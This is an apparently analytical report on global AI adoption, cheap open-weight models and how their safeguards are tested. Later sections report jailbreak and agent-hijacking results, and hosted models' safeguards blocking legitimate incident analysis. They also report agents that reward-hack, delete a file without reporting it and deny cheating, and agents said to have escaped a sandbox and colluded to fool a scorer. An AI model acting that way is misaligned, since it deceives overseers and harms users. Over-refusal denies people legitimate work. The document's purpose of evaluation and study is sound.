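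The people who are online in a poorly connected country are also unlikely to be typical of it, since they tend to live in cities and have more money and education than the rest of the population. If everyone else were connected, a smaller share of them would probably use generative AI, and Misra and colleagues caution that new users may have weaker digital skills. The highest figures in their data are even less reliable. Burundi's apparent user share of 55% among people online, for example, comes from dividing a regional average by the country's very small connected population.

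### Language and income

Use can rise quickly once access is no longer a problem. South Korea's user share went from 25.9% in the first half of 2025 to 40.6% in the second quarter of 2026, and Microsoft attributes part of this rise to better Korean in OpenAI's models. On questions from the Korean university entrance exam, GPT-3.5 scored 16, GPT-4o 75 and GPT-5 100. Japan followed a similar path. Between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, accuracy on a broad test of knowledge rose from about 50% to 80% in Japanese, and the gap with English shrank from 20 points to nine. Japan's user share later rose from 22.5% to 24.7% in a single quarter.

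The timing fits, but it doesn't isolate the effect of language. South Korea's government was promoting AI during the same months, and a trend for pictures in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation company, brought in millions of first-time users. Both countries are also rich, with good internet access and plenty of training text in their languages. They suggest that better language support can increase AI use when few other barriers remain. The effect could be much smaller for speakers of languages with little written material, who may also lack a reliable internet connection.

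Income affects most of these barriers, because it determines whether people can afford a device, mobile data or a subscription. Misra and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.83 between user share and income per person (1 would mean the two rankings were identical). Part of this correlation comes from their method, because their formula includes computer ownership, which is higher in richer countries.

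Even so, user shares can differ widely between countries with similar incomes, and a poorer country can have a higher share than a richer one. In the first half of 2025, Jordan, with an income per person of about $4,500, had a user share of 25%, close to the American share of 26%. Kuwait and Japan, with incomes of almost $34,000, had shares of 18% and 17%. Free services such as DeepSeek's may further weaken the link between income and use because they don't require a credit card or subscription.

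### How much people use AI

None of these figures measures how much each user does with AI. A country's user share can exceed 30% whether its users ask one question a month or work with AI all day. Microsoft nevertheless describes the growing number of countries above 30% as a rise in "intensity of use".

Even within one country, a minority of users can account for most AI use. In a hypothetical country, 15 of every 100 workers use AI on 250 days a year, 35 use it on 20 days, and 50 never use it. The user share is 50%, but the 15 heaviest users account for 84% of the days of use.

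The most detailed evidence for comparing countries comes from Anthropic's Economic Index, a research series on the use of Claude. Anthropic divides a country's share of Claude use by its share of the world's working-age population, so a value of 1 means the two shares are equal. The table compares these values from 2025 with Microsoft's user shares for the first half of that year.

| Country | AI user share (%) | Claude use relative to population |
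|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 58.6 | 4.6 |
| Canada | 33.5 | 2.9 |
| Indonesia | 11.7 | 0.36 |
| India | 14.2 | 0.27 |

The share of people using AI was 2.4 times as high in Canada as in India, but Claude use per person was almost 11 times as high. If Claude were typical of all AI products, the average Canadian user would use AI about four and a half times as much as the average Indian user. But Indian users may prefer other products. Because India's population is so large, it still accounted for 5.8% of all Claude use in November 2025, second only to the United States, according to Anthropic.

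Anthropic found that countries with 1% higher income per person had about 0.7% higher Claude use per person. This makes the comparison with older technologies less gloomy than it first appears, because Comin and Mestieri's measure of intensity already adjusts for use rising one for one with income. By Anthropic's figure, a country with a tenth of another's income per person would have about a fifth of its Claude use per person. That is still far less use, but twice as much relative to income.

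More recent figures suggest that use per person is becoming more concentrated in the leading countries. NeuronFeed, summarising Anthropic's data from February 2026, puts the top 20 countries' share of per-person use at 48%, up from 45% in the previous edition. Tarre (2026), in *Australia tops Claude usage per capita, Anthropic says*, reports that by July Australia ranked first, with more than six times the use expected for its population. These figures cover a single product over a short period, but they raise the possibility that the gap in use per person is growing while the ratio of user shares stays roughly constant.

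Experience could reinforce such a gap. The Decoder reports Anthropic's finding that people get better results the longer they have used Claude. They may learn from practice, or the earliest users may have already been more skilled. If practice is the reason, countries that started with heavy use will also get more from each additional hour.

Work is the most common use of Claude overall, but Anthropic (2026) found that the share of use for coursework is highest in the lowest-income countries, while the share for personal use is highest in rich ones. People in countries with little Claude use were also more likely to hand over a whole task, which Anthropic calls automation, than to work through it with the model.

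Paid subscriptions also suggest that heavy use is uneven across countries. According to OpenAI figures cited by Microsoft, South Korea is the second-largest market for paid ChatGPT subscriptions after the United States, although its population is much smaller than that of India, Indonesia or Brazil.

### Heavier use exposes different failures

A safety failure rate can be weighted by user share or by amount of use. Counting each person once shows how well protected a typical user is, while counting each request shows how many failures to expect in total. Heavy users dominate the second measure, so a safety property that protects most people may still be missing from most use.

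Heavy use also increasingly involves agents rather than chat. According to Anthropic (2026), Claude sessions now often consist of long-running agent tasks. Microsoft reports that pull requests (proposed changes to code) associated with AI agents on GitHub, where programmers share code, rose from 83,000 in May 2025 to 2.3 million in March 2026. An agent can delete files, send messages or follow hostile instructions hidden in a web page, and a standard refusal test, which consists of single requests, covers none of these failures.

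Small error rates also matter more in long tasks. If an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making a serious mistake at each step, and the steps are independent, it has an 18% chance of making at least one in a 200-step task, compared with 0.1% when answering a single question.

New users may also not know that a chatbot can invent facts, and a student who relies on one for coursework may not be able to check its answers easily. If people in countries with little AI use are more likely to hand over whole tasks, they have fewer chances to catch a mistake before it has consequences. A test for first-time users in these countries would measure false answers and bad advice in local languages as well as refusal. A test for heavy users would follow an agent through a complete task with its real tools and permissions.

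## Which cheap models people adopt and why

Which models people use and how they access them both affect the protection they get, but user-share figures don't show either. A cheap model can be a free app, a low-priced API, or weights that anyone can download. Downloading the weights is free, but running a capable model takes hardware that few people own, so the cheapest option for most individuals is a free app that runs on a company's servers.

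### Four cheap channels

Microsoft attributes the rise of DeepSeek's chatbot in 2025 to the company making it free and releasing the model under a licence that lets anyone reuse it. By Microsoft's estimates, published in January 2026, DeepSeek was strongest in the restricted markets of China, Russia, Iran, Cuba and Belarus. It was also growing quickly in Africa, helped by promotion and by partnerships with firms such as Huawei. Microsoft has little telemetry from several of these countries, so its list is more reliable than any exact share would be.

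People also choose the app when they could download the model. After the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, its app had more than 930,000 downloads in a week, three times as many as the week before, according to Sensor Tower estimates reported by Fortune (2026). Moonshot temporarily stopped accepting new subscriptions because demand was close to its capacity. K3 is an open-weight model, but people who install the app use the version Moonshot hosts, with any filters and monitoring the company applies.

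The second channel is the developer's own API, where companies that build products on a model pay by the token (a word or part of a word). If the model is open-weight, they can also buy access to it from another host, which is the third channel. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that one such host, Fireworks, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March. Such hosts are also appearing in poorer regions. Cassava Technologies is adding Nvidia's open models to its computing service for African businesses (Ngugi, 2026, *Cassava Brings Nvidia’s Open AI Models to Businesses Across Africa*).

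The fourth channel is a copy that people run themselves, which can be very cheap if the model is small. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes farmers in East Africa who point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model stored on the phone, even without a signal. But small hardware limits what a model can do. On a widely used index of model ability, the best model that runs on one server scores 10 points below the leader, and the best that runs on one graphics processor scores 23 points below.

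Running a copy of an open model also takes skill. In Mozilla's survey of developers, 79% used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both. But open models reached production (a product that customers use) 12 percentage points less often. Developers most often named computing costs, security or compliance concerns, and maintenance as obstacles.

### What people use on OpenRouter

No public dataset covers all four channels. The best data on the second and third comes from OpenRouter, which passes developers' requests to about 400 models from many companies and publishes each model's usage.

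*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked the ten most used open models on OpenRouter each month. Chinese models' share of those models' tokens rose from 2.8% to 72.7% in the 14 months to January 2026. That figure excludes closed models. Chinese models accounted for about half of all OpenRouter use in 2026, up from less than a quarter a year earlier, according to a New York Times analysis cited in Xinhua's *Chinese AI gaining popularity in Kenya for affordability, performance, customization* (2026).

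Mozilla found that by August 2026, eight of the top ten models on OpenRouter, ranked by tokens processed, were open-weight, and Chinese companies had built seven of those eight. That month, DeepSeek overtook Google in number of requests, after Google had led for 51 weeks.

OpenRouter's customers are not typical AI users, because they are mostly people who want to compare models and switch between them easily. A company that buys only from OpenAI has no reason to use the platform. OpenRouter's data also don't cover the free apps that most individuals use. A broader estimate, also from Mozilla, is that open models account for roughly a third of AI use but only 4% of revenue. The share of use is similar on Vercel, a platform for building web applications, where open models handled almost a third of AI requests in June 2026.

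### Downloads and derivatives

Lambert and Brand tracked Hugging Face's download counts, which include downloads by both people and programs, for about 1,500 leading language models. By March 2026, Chinese models had 1.15 billion cumulative downloads, American models 723 million and European models 163 million. Alibaba's Qwen family alone had 942 million, about twice as many as Meta's Llama.

Qwen is also the most common starting point for derivatives. Hugging Face's summer 2026 report, quoted by Constellation Research, counted 151,448 derivatives of Qwen and 82,506 of Google's models. Qwen was gaining 180 to 210 new derivatives a day. By the end of November, its total had passed 170,000, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026), a Chinese news summary of Hugging Face's autumn report.

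Alibaba's own count of Qwen derivatives is about twice as high. The company told Fortune (2026) in August, the month of Hugging Face's summer report, that there were more than 300,000. Fortune also reported that Alibaba's models were downloaded over three billion times in six months, more than three times what Lambert and Brand found for Qwen over more than two years. Part of the difference may come from other platforms, such as ModelScope in China, and from models that Lambert and Brand chose not to track.

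The rules for counting derivatives matter just as much. Lambert and Brand include a derivative only if its uploader names the original model and it has more than five downloads. They exclude copies that were only converted to run on a home computer. This exclusion makes sense for measuring new development, but many people run these conversions at home, and they are often quantized. Neither count includes derivatives that companies keep private.

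Even an accurate download count would be a poor measure of how many people a model reaches. theCUBE Research reports that, among repositories that state their model's size, 83% of downloads to date have gone to models with under one billion parameters and about 1% to those with over 100 billion. Many of the small models classify text or turn it into numbers that a search engine can compare, and are not chatbots. Lambert and Brand left such models out, and in their data models with 7–9 billion parameters had the largest share of downloads, at 34%, with models of 1–5 billion close behind.

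Downloads are also very concentrated. 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业* (2026), which summarises the summer report, reports that 1.5% of the repositories on Hugging Face receive 99.2% of downloads, while 85.6% have had fewer than 200 each. Testing the most downloaded models would cover nearly all downloads, but not nearly all use.

The two differ because Hugging Face records a download whenever a program requests a model's files. Software that tests new code may fetch the same small model many times a day without any person using it, while a hosting company may fetch a large one only once and store it.

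Lambert and Brand argue that downloads still correlate strongly with the available data on use. Both measures show the shift from American to Chinese models, but they can differ widely for individual developers. Qwen has several times as many downloads as DeepSeek, but DeepSeek led on OpenRouter in January 2026 with 31% of open-model tokens. Xiaomi was second with 27%, almost all from a model released in December 2025 that had no comparable share of downloads. Tokens or requests are a much better basis than downloads for calculating a use-weighted rate, even though they cover fewer channels.

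### How cheap the models are

The table compares list prices for an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai with those for Anthropic's closed models. The 2026 figures come from 凤凰网 and from 龙's *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国*.

| Model | Type | Price per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Open-weight | $4.40 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Closed | $5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.8 | Closed | $25 |
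| Claude Fable 5 | Closed | $50 |

GLM-5.2 costs less than a tenth as much as Fable 5 and scored higher in one test of web page design. But it is only slightly cheaper than Anthropic's smallest model, so low prices are not unique to open-weight models.

List prices can also exaggerate the savings, because one model may need more tokens than another to do the same job. On DeepSWE, a test of software engineering, the newer GLM-5.3 solved 69% of tasks at an average cost of $3.99, and Fable 5 solved 70% at $13.41. The open model was cheaper by a factor of about three, compared with a factor of eleven in list prices.

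These advantages can disappear quickly. DeepSeek raised its prices on 16 August 2026, multiplying the cost of output by 2.3 to 4.6 depending on the model. Village's *Closed AI models now dominate the price-performance frontier* (2026), an analysis by a software vendor, identified the strongest model at each cost per task. Open models were strongest at 41% of these price points in June but at only 3% by the end of October, and those were all at the cheaper end.

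Village's figures suggest that developers who choose purely on price might soon move back to closed models, so an estimate of which channels people use could be out of date within months. The figures do not show that open models lost customers, because Village gives every price point equal weight regardless of how many people buy at that price.

### How far behind they are

Capability lag is the time a cheap or open model takes to match a score first reached by a leading closed model. Recent estimates mostly fall between two and five months.

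In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counted the days between a closed model reaching a score and the first open model matching it. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, or almost six months. Hugging Face's autumn report puts the lag at two to five months, based on a leaderboard that combines several tests.

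Mozilla used a different scale, the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. The research organisation METR collects these data. Among closed models, this length doubles about every 5.5 months, and the best of them handle tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open models do. The lag follows from these two numbers:

lag = doubling time × log₂(ratio of task lengths) = 5.5 × log₂(1.74) ≈ 4.4 months

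Open models have been improving faster on this measure, doubling every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. This forecast is weak because Mozilla also finds that the gap reopens with each new generation of closed models. The research group Epoch AI estimates an average lag of about four months, using its own index of many tests.

Averages hide large differences between tasks. Open models are close to the leaders in coding, which matters most to the developers who use OpenRouter, but much further behind in some other fields. In a test of scientific work reported by 凤凰网, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 13% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63%. Most open models scored below 10%.

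These estimates also describe the largest open models, which usually run in data centres. Someone with a single graphics processor or a phone uses a much weaker model, so their lag is longer. The estimates therefore measure how soon a capability becomes available to anyone who can pay a host for it, but not what most users of cheap models can do.

### Why two African developers chose Qwen

JibuDocs, a Kenyan product, turns paper legal records into a searchable database. Its co-founder Sentai Simons adapted a Chinese model using about one million legal files and spent roughly $25,000 on development and maintenance, according to Xinhua's *Chinese open-source AI helps African innovators cut costs, develop local solutions* (2026). He estimates that a commercial service such as Claude would have cost over $1 million, and said there would be no business without that saving.

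That is about 2.5 cents per file, compared with more than a dollar, a ratio of at least 40 to 1. That gap is much wider than the price gap between GLM-5.2 and Fable 5, so Simons may have been comparing a very cheap open model with an expensive version of Claude. The million dollars is his own estimate, not a price quoted by Anthropic, and Xinhua is a Chinese state news agency with an interest in such stories. Even if the true ratio were 10 to 1, it could determine whether a small company gets started.

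Simons's team uses both DeepSeek and Qwen. Besides their price, he values being able to train them further on the company's own data. Kenya also has few of the processors that AI models run on. Michael Michie, who runs a Kenyan AI company, told Xinhua that most of his clients choose Chinese models because they cost less and need less computing power.

Sunflower, the Ugandan system, gives farmers weather updates and agricultural advice in more than 30 local languages. Its developer, Ernest Mwebaze, tested Chinese and American models before choosing Qwen. He found it handled Ugandan languages better, cost less, and was easier to adapt with local data.

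Mwebaze's later move to Gemma had practical reasons too. Gemma was easier to run on cheap hardware, cost about the same to train as Qwen 3, and could learn from speech as well as text, which is useful where many people cannot read. Munga concludes that African developers choose Chinese models for what they offer, not because they are Chinese, and would switch if American companies offered something better. Mwebaze's switch supports this, although one case cannot show how common such switches are.

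American companies have similar reasons. A representative of the Chinese developer MiniMax told Michigan Public (*American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models*, 2026) that one of its models did repetitive coding at a tenth of the cost of leading models. Jon Gordner, who runs a software startup, preferred to pay more because he thought the saving was not worth it if a cheaper model slowed the work down. Many companies use both cheaper and more expensive models. The Nigerian insurance technology firm Curacel still uses Western models but has added GLM models, which it finds cheaper for high-volume tasks such as extracting data.

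None of these developers mentions refusal or any other safety property as a reason for their choice. This is weak evidence that safety didn't matter to them, because the articles are about cost and business, and Xinhua would have little reason to bring up weaknesses in Chinese models. But if developers choose on price, language and ease of adaptation, the safety of a cheap product depends on a model picked for other reasons, and its users, such as a Ugandan farmer who asks Sunflower about the weather, don't get to choose the model.

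### Do users move away from models that refuse?

Safety could also affect adoption directly. If people leave a model because it refuses legitimate work, the models that refuse less will gain users.

This can lower the use-weighted rate even if no model changes. Suppose one model refuses 90% of harmful test requests and has 80% of all use, while another refuses 50% and has the remaining 20%. The use-weighted refusal rate is 82%. If a quarter of the first model's use moves to the second, the rate falls to 74%. A test that compares each copy with its original would not detect this drop.

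People's preference for models that refuse less weakens safety only to the extent that models with fewer mistaken refusals also refuse fewer harmful requests. Users with honest purposes object to refusals of legitimate requests, and they gain nothing from a model that also helps criminals. If developers could train models to distinguish legitimate requests from harmful ones, a model could refuse nearly all harmful requests and still keep its users.

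A security incident in July 2026 shows how hard the distinction can be. An autonomous AI agent broke into part of Hugging Face's systems through a malicious dataset, stole credentials and moved between several groups of servers over a weekend. To reconstruct the attack, the company's security team needed to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, full of real attack commands and malicious code.

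The team first sent this material to leading models through commercial APIs, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies those models as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable, and the intruder as OpenAI's models. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the safeguards could not distinguish someone responding to an attack from the attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own hardware and finished the analysis in hours, when it would usually have taken days.

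Hugging Face, a legitimate user, clearly turned to an open-weight model because of a safeguard. But this does not show that GLM-5.2's weights were less safe, because the blocks may have come from filters around the hosted models rather than the weights themselves. Running the model locally also kept the stolen credentials in the log on the company's systems. A careful security team might have preferred a local model for that reason alone.

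Hugging Face, whose business depends on open models, wrote that the incident was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models, and advised security teams to have a capable local model ready before an attack. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, went further in an interview for *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026), calling closed models dangerous to rely on during an attack and praising open ones for letting his team work "without asking anyone's permission". David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, argued that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese ones would do.

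Sacks's argument points to a second way selection could work. Developers who fear losing customers may weaken their own safeguards, which would lower the refusal rate for everyone who stays. Developers could also give verified security teams broader access, which would remove those teams' reason to leave without changing what other users can do.

Beyond cases like this one, there is little evidence that people choose models because they refuse less. People have made thousands of derivatives specifically to remove safeguards, which shows some demand for less refusal. It doesn't show how much those models are used, or whether their users had a legitimate task that another model refused. Price explains the growth of Chinese models on OpenRouter at least as well as refusals do. Mozilla's survey doesn't settle the question, because it asked developers what makes open models difficult to use, and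 their answers would not include refusals by closed models.

Some evidence points the other way. DeepSeek's official chatbot became popular even though its risk control system rejected far more of the company's safety test questions than the model did on its own. Most people probably never ask such questions, so they have no reason to leave. Some customers also look for protection. About a quarter of the developers in Mozilla's survey named security, privacy or compliance as an obstacle to using open models, and closed providers attract such customers by including certified data protection as standard. But these concerns are mostly about the customer's own data, and a company can have them without caring whether the model refuses to help someone else build a weapon.

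A better test would track whether individual customers switch models after a mistaken refusal while prices stay the same. OpenRouter and similar platforms could run this test well because they can see when a customer sends a refused request to a different model. Mistaken refusals are most likely to influence which model people choose in fields such as security research, where legitimate and harmful requests look alike. Those fields may account for a small share of all use but a large share of the use that safeguards are meant to control.

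## How safe cheap models are at release

A copy of a cheap model can keep only the safeguards that the original had, so calculating the survival ratio requires a reliable measure of the original's safeguards at release. The developer may not provide one. The Chinese company Z.ai published coding scores but no safeguard results when it released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, according to *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI evaluator. Much of the evidence on cheap models comes from outside evaluators like CAISI, which differ in what they test and what they have at stake.

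### How a refusal test works

A refusal test starts with a set of harmful requests, such as a request for help with a cyberattack. Researchers send each one to the model, and a judge marks each response as a refusal, a harmful answer or something in between. The judge is usually another language model, because human experts are slow and expensive.

A judge's mistakes matter most when harmful answers are rare. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 2% of requests, and the judge catches all of them but also wrongly flags 3% of the refusals as harmful. The measured rate is then about 5%, more than twice the true rate.

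Researchers also need to test for needless refusals, using harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones, such as how to kill a frozen computer program. Otherwise, a model that refused everything would get a perfect score.

Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) describes an index that combines both sets. It averages the refusal rate on harmful requests with the share of harmless requests answered, and gives refusals more weight. If refusals counted double, a model that refused everything would score 67 out of 100, while one that refused 85% of harmful requests and answered 95% of harmless ones would score 88. The index covers only harms that almost everyone condemns, so it leaves out bias and manipulation, where the right answer is a matter of judgment.

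Many tests use jailbreaks as well as plain requests. Jailbreaks are prompts written to get around a model's refusals, so they show how it responds to someone who has looked up a trick rather than someone who simply asks. A model can do well on one type of request and badly on the other, so a refusal rate means little unless the type is also reported.

A model can also look safe because it doesn't understand the question. Here are invented results for one model, given the same 100 harmful requests in English and in a language it barely knows:

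| Outcome | English | Little-known language |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 90 | 40 |
| Usable harmful answer | 10 | 15 |
| Confused or irrelevant text | 0 | 45 |

In the second language, the model understood only 55 of the harmful requests and refused 40 of those, or 73%. Its tendency to refuse is much weaker there than in English, but a judge that looks only for harmful answers would miss most of the loss. It would count confused answers as safe and score the model 85% safe, compared with 90% in English. Testing the harmless requests would reveal the problem, because the model would give confused answers to many of those too.

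CAISI measures how detailed a model's response is, as well as whether the model agrees to help. To measure detail, it counts how many of the key terms needed for a useful answer appear in the response. When CAISI used jailbreaks on GLM-5.2, the model's answers often became less detailed. Measuring compliance alone would not have shown this.

### Chinese open models in American tests

The most quoted figures on a cheap model's safeguards come from CAISI's September 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek. According to BABL AI's *U.S. Evaluation Finds China's DeepSeek AI Models Lagging, Risky*, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of malicious requests under a jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models. Agents built on R1-0528, an updated version of R1, were 12 times as likely as American models to follow planted malicious instructions. In simulations, the DeepSeek agents sent phishing messages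 and ran malware.

DeepSeek's next generation seems no better protected. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) of FAR.AI, a research organisation that tests AI safeguards, attacked DeepSeek V4 Pro with requests about weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and terrorism. Attackers with little skill succeeded 98–100% of the time in every area. A public jailbreak written for the previous model worked unchanged, and anyone with API access could use it.

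These results come from different sets of requests, so the rise from 94% to nearly 100% isn't evidence that DeepSeek's models became less safe. But in both generations, their refusals gave almost no protection against a known jailbreak. V4 Pro almost never refuses under that kind of attack, so a copy of it could hardly refuse less often.

GLM-5.2 has a more mixed record. CAISI tested it on 30 requests for help with cyberattacks, each with a clearly stated malicious purpose, then again with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. GLM-5.2 refused most requests both times. The sample is small, so each request moves the result by more than three percentage points, but a model as weak as DeepSeek V4 Pro would still have stood out.

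On longer tasks, however, GLM-5.2 never refused. CAISI gave it ten tasks from ExploitBench, in which an agent receives a flawed version of V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, along with the patch that fixes the flaw. The agent must then build the most powerful attack it can. Ten tasks is a small sample, and a model that refuses such tasks a quarter of the time would have about a 6% chance of refusing none of them.

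It is less clear that GLM-5.2 should have refused. The tasks had no openly malicious purpose, and security teams build the same kind of attack to find out how serious a flaw is. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 for its investigation after the safeguards on commercial services blocked its requests. The ExploitBench result shows that GLM-5.2 doesn't restrict this work, which helps both defenders and attackers.

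How much it helps them depends on the model's ability. On the full ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 reached 21% of the possible steps towards a working attack. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 38% and GPT-5.5 reached 41%, both with their outer safeguards switched off. So GLM-5.2 has roughly half the measured ability of the other two, and people can use it without anyone's permission.

GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models tested, but much more often and in more detail than the American ones. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so some may have been useless to an attacker.

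Newer and more capable models show the same gap in cyber tasks. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 and found it stronger than GLM-5.2 on the same preliminary cyber tests. CAISI reports that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop the model from attempting to develop attacks or carry out offensive operations. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* that Anthropic also found weak safeguards in GLM-5.3, Z.ai's successor to GLM-5.2, and found that people could easily use it to produce harmful content.

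### Who runs the tests

Anthropic competes with Z.ai on price and has an obvious interest in showing that cheaper models are dangerous. CAISI belongs to a government that wants American models to win, though it is not a competitor itself. When it published the DeepSeek results, the US Commerce Secretary called reliance on the company's models "dangerous and shortsighted" (Ticong, 2025, *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*). CAISI's announcement listed DeepSeek's security shortcomings alongside those in performance, cost and adoption.

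There are still reasons to trust the measurements. CAISI chose its capability tests for DeepSeek V4 in advance, so it could not pick the ones that made the model look bad. It also concluded that V4 cost less than other models of similar ability, which an agency trying to discredit DeepSeek would be unlikely to publish.

Some of CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 were favourable. CAISI tried 31 public methods of agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, a calendar event or a document that the agent reads. None worked on GLM-5.2. When CAISI searched automatically for attacks tailored to each model, GLM-5.2 took longer to hijack than the other open models, though not as long as the American closed ones.

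Artificial Analysis worked with Nvidia and Microsoft to develop a list of AI risks for businesses, and its supporters include several companies that make or distribute models. These ties could influence which harms the index covers, but they are less likely to affect individual scores because four of the five tests are public.

### Bare weights and finished products

CAISI tested the safeguards of American and Chinese models under different conditions. It tested Claude and GPT-5.5 through their commercial services, with the filters the public gets, but downloaded GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6 and ran them on its own servers without filters. Artificial Analysis also tests closed models through their developers' own services and open models as local copies without safety classifiers.

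This set-up fairly measures what a determined attacker faces, but not what most users of cheap models encounter in a free app or through a hosting company. In DeepSeek's own test of R1, adding the company's risk control system cut unsafe answers by two thirds. CAISI notes that its results might have been different if it had used Z.ai's or DeepSeek's API.

The comparison also can't show how much of the gap comes from the models' trained weights and how much from filters. To find out, CAISI would have to test the American models with their filters off, as it did for capability, or test the Chinese models through their official services.

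CAISI tested a version of GLM-5.2 stored at 8 bits per parameter instead of 16, because Z.ai appears to serve that version to its own customers. In that respect, the test was closer to real use than a test of the original weights would have been. CAISI confirmed that the compressed version matched Z.ai's published scores in science and mathematics, but this check did not cover refusal.

Closed models tested as finished products also differ widely in safety. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) measured how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak four of them into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks, but Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be reliably jailbroken for less than $300. A developer that controls the service around its model doesn't necessarily use that control well. FAR.AI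 based its proposed minimum standard entirely on defences that other developers already use.

Low failure rates can also be misleading when an attacker can keep trying. In November 2026, the security company Gray Swan ran a public contest in which people tried to break 24 models. According to its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, attempts succeeded least often against OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra (0.3%) and most often against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (11.4%). If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 20 would have a 6% chance of breaking Terra at least once and a 91% chance of breaking Nemotron.

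### Agents that cheat

Refusal tests measure whether a model will help someone do harm. An agent can also cause harm while doing an ordinary job for an honest user, for example by reward hacking, which means passing the check on a task without doing the task properly.

Gray Swan's tracker, launched in December 2026, includes a test of 20 models. Each model runs repeatedly through 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes a scenario in which an agent had to free up storage space. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. The table combines figures from both sources.

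| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1 |
| Four open-weight models | Various | 16.6 to 44.1 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6 |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8 |

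Small differences in this table mean little. The score is an average over 25 scenarios, so a model that always cheats in one scenario and never in the others gets 4%. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The difference between 4% and 63% is far too large to be this kind of noise.

Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that developers can't train on them, but this also means outsiders can't check them. It pays for the public tests itself but sells private evaluations to AI developers, and it is building more benchmarks with Nvidia.

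Other researchers have found much more cheating among leading models. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity challenges under three sets of instructions and checked all 1,518 attempts. With no warning against cheating, 37% of apparent successes involved it, and only one model never cheated. Models searched the internet for published solutions or read the answer from the test's files. The strictest warning reduced the cheating rate from 33% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more when warned. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that all five models in a UK AI Security Institute test cheated on cyber tasks, and that most denied it when asked.

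These results are consistent with Gray Swan's low figures if how much models cheat depends heavily on the situation. Hard challenges with an answer hidden nearby probably lead models to cheat more than everyday office tasks do. Teammates also affect how often an agent cheats. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents built on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone cheated 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. A rate measured on single agents may therefore be far too low for a team.

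The intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026 began with this kind of cheating. According to Faisal, OpenAI's agents were taking a cybersecurity test when they escaped their isolated environment. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board while looking for ways to fool the automatic scorer. OpenAI's newest models have the lowest cheating rates in Gray Swan's test, but that test doesn't involve a thousand agents working together.

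### Price, size, developer or country?

Country explains little of the spread in cheating. American companies made both the models that cheated least and the two that cheated most.

Openness and filters are harder to rule out as explanations for differences in refusal, because most of the Chinese models in these tests are open and ran without filters, while most of the American ones are closed and ran with them. It is more useful to compare the Chinese models with American open models. Nemotron, an American open model, was the easiest model to break in Gray Swan's November contest. Attackers also hijacked it through hidden instructions 94% of the time on a test that allows 15 attempts. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model, withstood every public hijacking method that CAISI tried. The two hijacking tests differ too much to rank the models, but the results give no reason to think that an open model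 is safer because it is American.

The developer matters more. The seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, as did the models that resisted jailbreaks in FAR.AI's test. Grok did badly in both tests. But the developer alone doesn't predict a model's result, since Google's models range from 8% to 63% and Anthropic's from 4% to at least 14%.

The effect of a model's price is difficult to separate from that of its age. Gemini 3.8 Flash, from Google's cheaper line, cheated far more than any Gemini 4 model, the highest rate among which was 19.5%, but it also belongs to an earlier generation. Anthropic's cheating rate fell from 14% with Opus 5 to 4% with Opus 5.5, which suggests that newer training can make a large difference within one product line.

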